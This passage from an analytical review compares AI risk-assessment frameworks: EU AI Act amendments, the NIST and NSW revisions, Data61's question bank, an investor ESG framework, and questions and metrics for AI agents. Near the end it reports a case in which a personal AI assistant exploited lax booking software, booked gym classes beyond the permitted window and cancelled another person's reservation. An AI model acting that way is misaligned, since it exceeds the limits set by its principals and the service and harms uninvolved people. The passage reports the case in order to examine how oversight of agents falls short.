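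Registration is less clear, because the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) includes the registration of high-risk systems in the EU database among the key changes, but the website's list of eleven omits it. A provider answering the bank's question on registration should check the regulation itself.

An assessor needs to consider another amendment before turning to the 21 questions. AI inside a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", and the 2024 text left the limits of that term unclear. The amendment excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, user assistance or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that checks the finish on a machine's casing may therefore have no high-risk duties, in which case there is no need to score it against them.

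The list of banned practices has also grown from eight to ten. Since 2 December 2026, it has included AI for making non-consensual intimate images and AI for making child sexual abuse material. An assessor who screens projects against the 2024 list would miss both.

### Revisions to the NIST and New South Wales sources

Two of the five original frameworks are also changing. The web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In July 2025, the White House instructed NIST, through the AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The bank's questions about fairness and about environmental or social harm are the most likely to lose their basis in the NIST framework. They would still be worth asking because the risks would remain, but the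 bank's "NIST" label would need a version number so that readers don't look for passages that no longer exist.

The bank's New South Wales questions come from a document that the state has since replaced. New South Wales introduced a redesigned AI Assessment Framework in January 2026, according to Pollock (2026), in *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*. Data61 helped to build it. NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* describes the old approach as "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" and reports that assessments now take under 30 minutes instead of days. Digital NSW explains that everyone starts with 16 questions and only higher-risk uses go on to a more detailed toolkit.

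The redesign is also a sign of how Data61's thinking has developed. CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* separates "intrinsic" risks, which exist whether a person or a machine does the task, from "design" risks, which depend on how engineers build the system. For example, irreversible harm is an intrinsic risk, while the lack of a way to seek redress is a design risk. The distinction lets a health expert judge whether a hospital should attempt a project while engineers work on making it safer.

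Here, Data61 also avoided questions of the form "Have you used X safeguard?" and concentrated on the conditions that create a risk. Many questions in the Responsible AI Question Bank do take that form, such as whether a team has measures to ensure traceability. Such questions suit a legal check, because the law often demands a particular safeguard, but they are less suited to discovering a danger for which nobody has yet thought of a safeguard.

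CSIRO warns that score-based systems can become inconsistent when their thresholds are poorly calibrated, and this could happen with T. The New South Wales tool applies rules before it calculates a total. Certain combinations, such as sensitive data without a means of redress, mark a project as high-risk, and a further layer looks for high risks that those rules may have missed. The tool then compares the total with these earlier results to find disagreements. The bank's compliance score has no such safeguard against a good total that conceals a serious failure.

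CSIRO reports testing the new logic on more than 2,400 use cases, far more than the eight projects behind the bank. Only 20 of the use cases had risk levels known in advance, and these served as a control group. The test gives some assurance that the tool classifies familiar cases as its designers expect, but it can't show that two officials describing the same system would choose the same answers.

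In August 2026, New South Wales replaced its own AI ethics policy with one that adopts Australia's AI Ethics Principles (Gliddon, 2026, *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*). Its agencies must now follow the same eight principles that Data61 used to sort the bank's questions.

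## Adding evidence and remedies: the investor framework, metrics and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Most of the bank's questions can be answered with a yes or a no, so they are quick to use but easy to satisfy. For example, a company asked whether it has a process for reporting serious AI incidents can answer "yes" whether it has a staffed hotline or only a two-page policy that nobody has read since its approval. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the 2024 paper, warning of a "checkbox mentality" that leads to low-quality documents and processes.

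Lee and colleagues reply that a "yes" should come with evidence, and that the questions need the metrics missing from the first version. They also suggest using the answers to detailed questions together as a crude measure for the broad question above them. This doesn't help much, because an organisation could answer "yes" to every detailed question even if the documents behind its answers were poor. Evidence and metrics are more promising, but they had been tried only on a smaller set of questions, in a project with investors.

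### Metrics for accountability

In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) had begun to collect metrics for accountability, one of the eight principles. They drew on 40 academic studies and 24 non-academic documents, and grouped the metrics under three criteria. Of the four earlier sets of metrics they compared with their own, only Singapore's AI Verify covered accountability.

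| Criterion | What it concerns | Process metrics | Examples of product metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for each part of the work, and whether they are competent to do it | Roles and responsibilities; governance committee; risk tolerance; training; capability assessment | Position descriptions, training certificates |
| Auditability | Whether an outsider could check what happened | Data provenance; model provenance; system provenance and logging; auditing | Provenance records, audit reports |
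| Redressability | How the organisation puts things right | Incident reporting and response; built-in redundancy | Incident records, backup components |

The catalogue's names for its metrics come from software measurement. A process metric is a procedure that the organisation should follow, a product metric is an output of that procedure, and a resource metric is a law, guideline or tool that helps people follow it. In training, for example, the process is teaching staff what their roles require, the resources include the EU AI Act and published guidelines, and the product is a certificate. "Provenance" means a record of where something came from and how it has changed.

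Most of the entries are actions to take or documents to hold rather than numerical measures, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics mainly support a yes/no assessment. The original objection therefore still applies, now to the evidence. An assessor looks for a training certificate instead of asking whether a company trains its staff, but a certificate, like a policy, can lack substance.

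The "key considerations" under each process metric are more useful. For auditing, they include whether the auditors are independent, whether outsiders take part, and whether audits happen before deployment, after deployment and after an incident. An assessor who works through these can probably tell a serious audit from a formality, although this still takes judgement. When they wrote the paper, Xia and colleagues were testing the metrics with users and planned more sophisticated scoring.

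### Judging companies from the outside

*Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera et al., 2024) describes a framework that combines questions and metrics for investors, which Data61 built with Alphinity Investment Management, an Australian investment firm. Many investors already judge companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors, such as emissions, working conditions and the quality of the board. The framework adds a company's use of AI to these factors.

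The team interviewed 28 companies between April and September 2023, using five to ten questions adapted to each one, and developed the framework between September 2023 and March 2024. The interviews shaped the 42-question assessment but did not test it, though short descriptions of the project can give the impression that the team tried the finished assessment on those companies. The only testing came from the investors on the team, who tried successive drafts in their own work and discussed changes with the researchers every week for nearly five months. This is reasonable evidence that investors can use the framework, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right.

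About 40% of the companies interviewed had an internal policy on responsible AI, but only 10% had published one. Many had not thought about the risks of AI bought from suppliers, and none raised human rights or modern slavery as a concern. The team therefore made having a public policy one of its indicators and included a question about third-party risks.

These percentages probably make companies in general look better than they are. Of the companies invited, 34% declined to take part, some because they had made little progress with AI. Because companies were sharing sensitive information, the team did not record the interviews, so the findings rest on notes that outsiders can't check. As a partial safeguard, the investors and the AI researchers analysed the notes separately before combining their conclusions.

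The framework has three parts, which an investor can use separately or in order:

1. **AI use cases.** The investor finds out which uses of AI matter most in a company's industry. The team analysed 27 uses, three in each of nine sectors, by their legal risk, their effects on nine environmental and social topics, and whether they could affect an industry or the whole economy.
2. **Governance indicators.** The investor checks ten features of the company, such as whether a board committee is responsible for AI and whether staff track AI incidents. Each is worth one point. A score of 0 to 3 is weak, 4 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 strong.
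3. **Deep dive.** The investor examines the company under Australia's eight principles, with one lead question for each principle and 42 more detailed questions drawn from the bank. She can narrow these down by topic. Choosing carbon emissions, for example, leaves four questions, three about environmental effects and one about suppliers.

In the use-case analysis, Lee and colleagues set the impact level by counting the topics that a use of AI affects, whether for better or worse. A system that improved all nine would get the same "high" as one that damaged all nine. The level makes sense for an investor deciding where to look first, but it doesn't measure harm.

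### How an answer becomes a rating

In the deep dive, the investor replaces yes and no with a score from 0 to 5. A company gets 0 if it provides no evidence, 1 if it provides very little, 2 to 4 for a moderate amount, and 5 if investors need nothing more. The average of the scores under a principle gives the suggested rating:

| Average score | Rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5 or more | Strong |
| 3 to just under 4.5 | Moderate |
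| 1.5 to just under 3 | Weak |
| Below 1.5 | Unacceptable |

The investor can override the result. Alphinity and CSIRO's public report, *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), lists the second-highest rating as "acceptable", although its worked example also uses "moderate".

The scale measures how much a company discloses, not how well it behaves. This is understandable, because investors have to rely largely on what companies tell them. But a company with careful internal controls could score 0 if it kept them private, while one with mediocre controls could score 5 by describing them in full. The problem seems to be common, since about three in four of the interviewed companies with a policy had not made it public.

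The metrics are supposed to provide evidence for the scores. One question under accountability is whether the company has a clear process for telling outsiders, such as regulators and communities, about serious AI incidents. Its metric is the number of incidents reported to them. This number is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many incidents the company had and how willing it was to report them. A company that reported none, for example, may have had none or hidden them all. The share of serious incidents that the company reported would be more informative, but an investor could calculate it only if the company kept a complete internal record and shared it with her.

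Lee and colleagues provide no rule for converting a metric into a score, so the investor uses it only as a reference point. Not every question has a metric, and two of the sample questions in the public report list "N/A" instead. Lee and colleagues give the total number of metrics as 42 in one place and 43 in another. They suggest making six mandatory for high-risk systems or foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots): energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, waste, system performance, model size and training time. These are easier to measure than anything under accountability, where the bank has the most questions.

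Alphinity and CSIRO illustrate the process with an Australian consumer company that uses AI in its supply chain and plans to use it in marketing and customer service. The company scores 5 out of 10 for governance, so the investor then examines it under four of the principles. Its accountability is rated "acceptable", although it does not mention keeping records that would let anyone trace what its AI systems did. The investor sets the company four goals, including a public policy and a social impact assessment, but none concerns record-keeping. Averaging allows this because stronger results can offset a gap, as they can in the total of the bank's EU compliance score.

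Alphinity and Data61 released the framework in April 2024. (The question bank paper gives April 2023, which must be a misprint, as the interviews were only starting then.) According to Lee and colleagues, 23 media outlets covered it within a day. In the first week, more than 1,000 people downloaded the report and around 100 downloaded the toolkit, which required contact details. These figures measure interest in the framework, and the toolkit figure is the better guide to how many people meant to use it. Testing the accuracy of the ratings would mean comparing them with, for example, the companies' later incidents or a second investor's independent ratings. As a first step, the team planned in 2024 to survey the people who had downloaded the material.

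### Patterns and questions for AI agents

The bank's original questions assume a system that produces a prediction, a recommendation or some text, and a person who decides what to do with it. An AI agent carries out tasks on a user's behalf, planning the steps itself and using tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone has looked at them.

Data61 also studied how to design agents. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a review of 57 studies and describes 18 patterns. The entries resemble those in the group's earlier catalogue of remedies, but they add the "forces" that make each problem difficult. In the "passive goal creator" pattern, the agent works out what a user wants from what she types and from its memory of earlier work. The difficulty is that users want a quick response but may not explain themselves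 fully. A "proactive goal creator" also uses other tools to gather information about the user's situation, which presumably means collecting more data about her. In other patterns, a person, a second agent or the agent itself reviews a plan before the agent acts on it.

*Agentic Design Patterns* (2026), a rival attempt to organise the subject, classes the CSIRO catalogue among collections of "specific architectural choices" and objects that most existing approaches lack a unifying theory. Specific patterns are useful to an engineer with a particular problem. The objection has more force for someone who wants to know whether 18 patterns are enough, since a list compiled from published work can't show what that work has missed.

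In the question bank paper, Lee and colleagues match 13 questions to five components that a developer could build into an agent.

| Component | What it does | Questions | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous risk assessor | Monitors and assesses risks while the agent runs | 3 | ISO 42001 |
| Black box recorder | Records what the agent does and shares the data | 3 | ALTAI, Canada |
| Explainer | Sets out the agent's abilities, limits and reasons | 3 | ALTAI, NIST |
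| Multimodal guardrail | Controls what goes into and comes out of the foundation model, including images and sound | 2 | ALTAI |
| AIBOM registry | Lists the models, tools and other agents it depends on (an "AI bill of materials") | 2 | None given |

Only one of the five, the guardrail, appears under that name among the 18 patterns. Lee and colleagues credit the set to a separate 2023 collection of agent patterns. The registry questions have no source, which suggests that the frameworks behind the bank contained little about software that assembles its own tools.

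Rewording the older questions for agents has also changed their meaning. Under ISO 42001, managers are expected to assess risks, but the new question is "Does the agent conduct AI risk assessment?" An agent that misunderstands its task may misjudge the task's risks for the same reason, so a "yes" is less reassuring than it would be if a manager did the assessment. Lee and colleagues do not say who should check the agent's assessment.

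Lee and colleagues add eight questions about the company that supplies the foundation model, such as whether it brings in outside experts and whether it tests the model throughout its life. The evidence is documents such as a testing report or a summary of the training data. A small firm building an agent can't inspect a supplier's model, so it depends on what the supplier chooses to publish, as the investors do. They offer all these questions as a demonstration and report no trial on a working agent.

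### Following one risk: missing logs

If an agent books a flight with its user's credit card and buys the wrong ticket, nobody can tell without a log whether the user's instructions were vague, the model misread them, or the price changed during the booking. Data61's materials address this risk in three places.

- **The questions.** An assessor asks whether the agent has a logging function, whether it records all its recommendations or decisions, and whether it shares the records with the people involved when required.
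- **The metric.** Under "system provenance and logging", Xia and colleagues recommend logging users' requests and the system's responses, incidents and the steps taken to resolve them, and every change to the system's settings. The product metrics are the logs themselves and an automatic logging feature.
- **The component.** The black box recorder stores inputs, outputs, processing steps and anomalies, along with who used the system and how. Lee and colleagues connect it closely with the registry, presumably because a log is much less useful if nobody knows which version of a model or tool was running.

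Lee and colleagues match the questions to the recorder, but the metric comes from a different paper, and the reader has to make the connection. Even then, the answer is only a yes or a no, so a team could answer yes with a recorder that misses the bookings that go wrong.

An assessor could measure how complete the log is by comparing it with records that the team doesn't control. If airlines confirmed 200 bookings and the log has complete entries for 188 of them, it is 94% complete, and the assessor would investigate the other 12. This measures only completeness, but a team would find it much harder to satisfy with a policy that nobody reads.

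### Starting from what an agent can do

A log can help explain a mistake afterwards, but preventing one takes other measures. Liming Zhu, one of the bank's creators, describes a recent Australian case in CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026). Someone asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant found that the booking software did not enforce its own rules, and it booked further ahead than members were supposed to. When the user asked to move up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled somebody else's reservation.

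The 13 questions would probably not have prevented this. One covers harmful outputs, but only those that reach "users and other components", and the person who lost a place was neither. None is directly about which actions the agent may take, or with whose permission. The general questions about risk assessment might have prompted a thoughtful developer to think of the problem herself.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) starts instead from what an agent can do. It presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singaporean university, in which developers list an agent's capabilities, such as running code, deleting files or making purchases. Each capability has its own risks, and each risk has recommended technical controls. For an agent that can make bookings, the risks would include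 unauthorised transactions, which is much closer to what went wrong at the gym. Other risks apply to every agent because they come from its parts or its overall design. One of these, which covers missing logs, is that nobody can audit failures "due to missing decision traces".

The developers then rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and set aside those below their organisation's chosen threshold. For an imaginary research assistant, this reduces 38 risks to 10, with 17 controls to adopt or adapt. For an imaginary coding agent, 25 of 48 risks remain, partly because its owner chose a lower threshold. This approach takes an engineer from a risk to a remedy more directly than Data61's separate bank, metrics and patterns do. But it covers fewer topics, because it concentrates on safety and security and includes little on matters such as an organisation's environmental impact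 or a person's right to appeal.

Its ratings also depend on judgement, as those in the Data61 trials did, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers could give the same agent to two teams, each using a different method, and count the problems each team finds before deployment.

With either method, someone would still need to watch the agent at work. Zhu argues that extra rules may help but can't cover every route a capable agent might find, and that even a clear rule depends on the agent understanding when it applies. He therefore looks to supervision from outside the model, and asks whether the model's maker or the organisation or country using it should be in charge.
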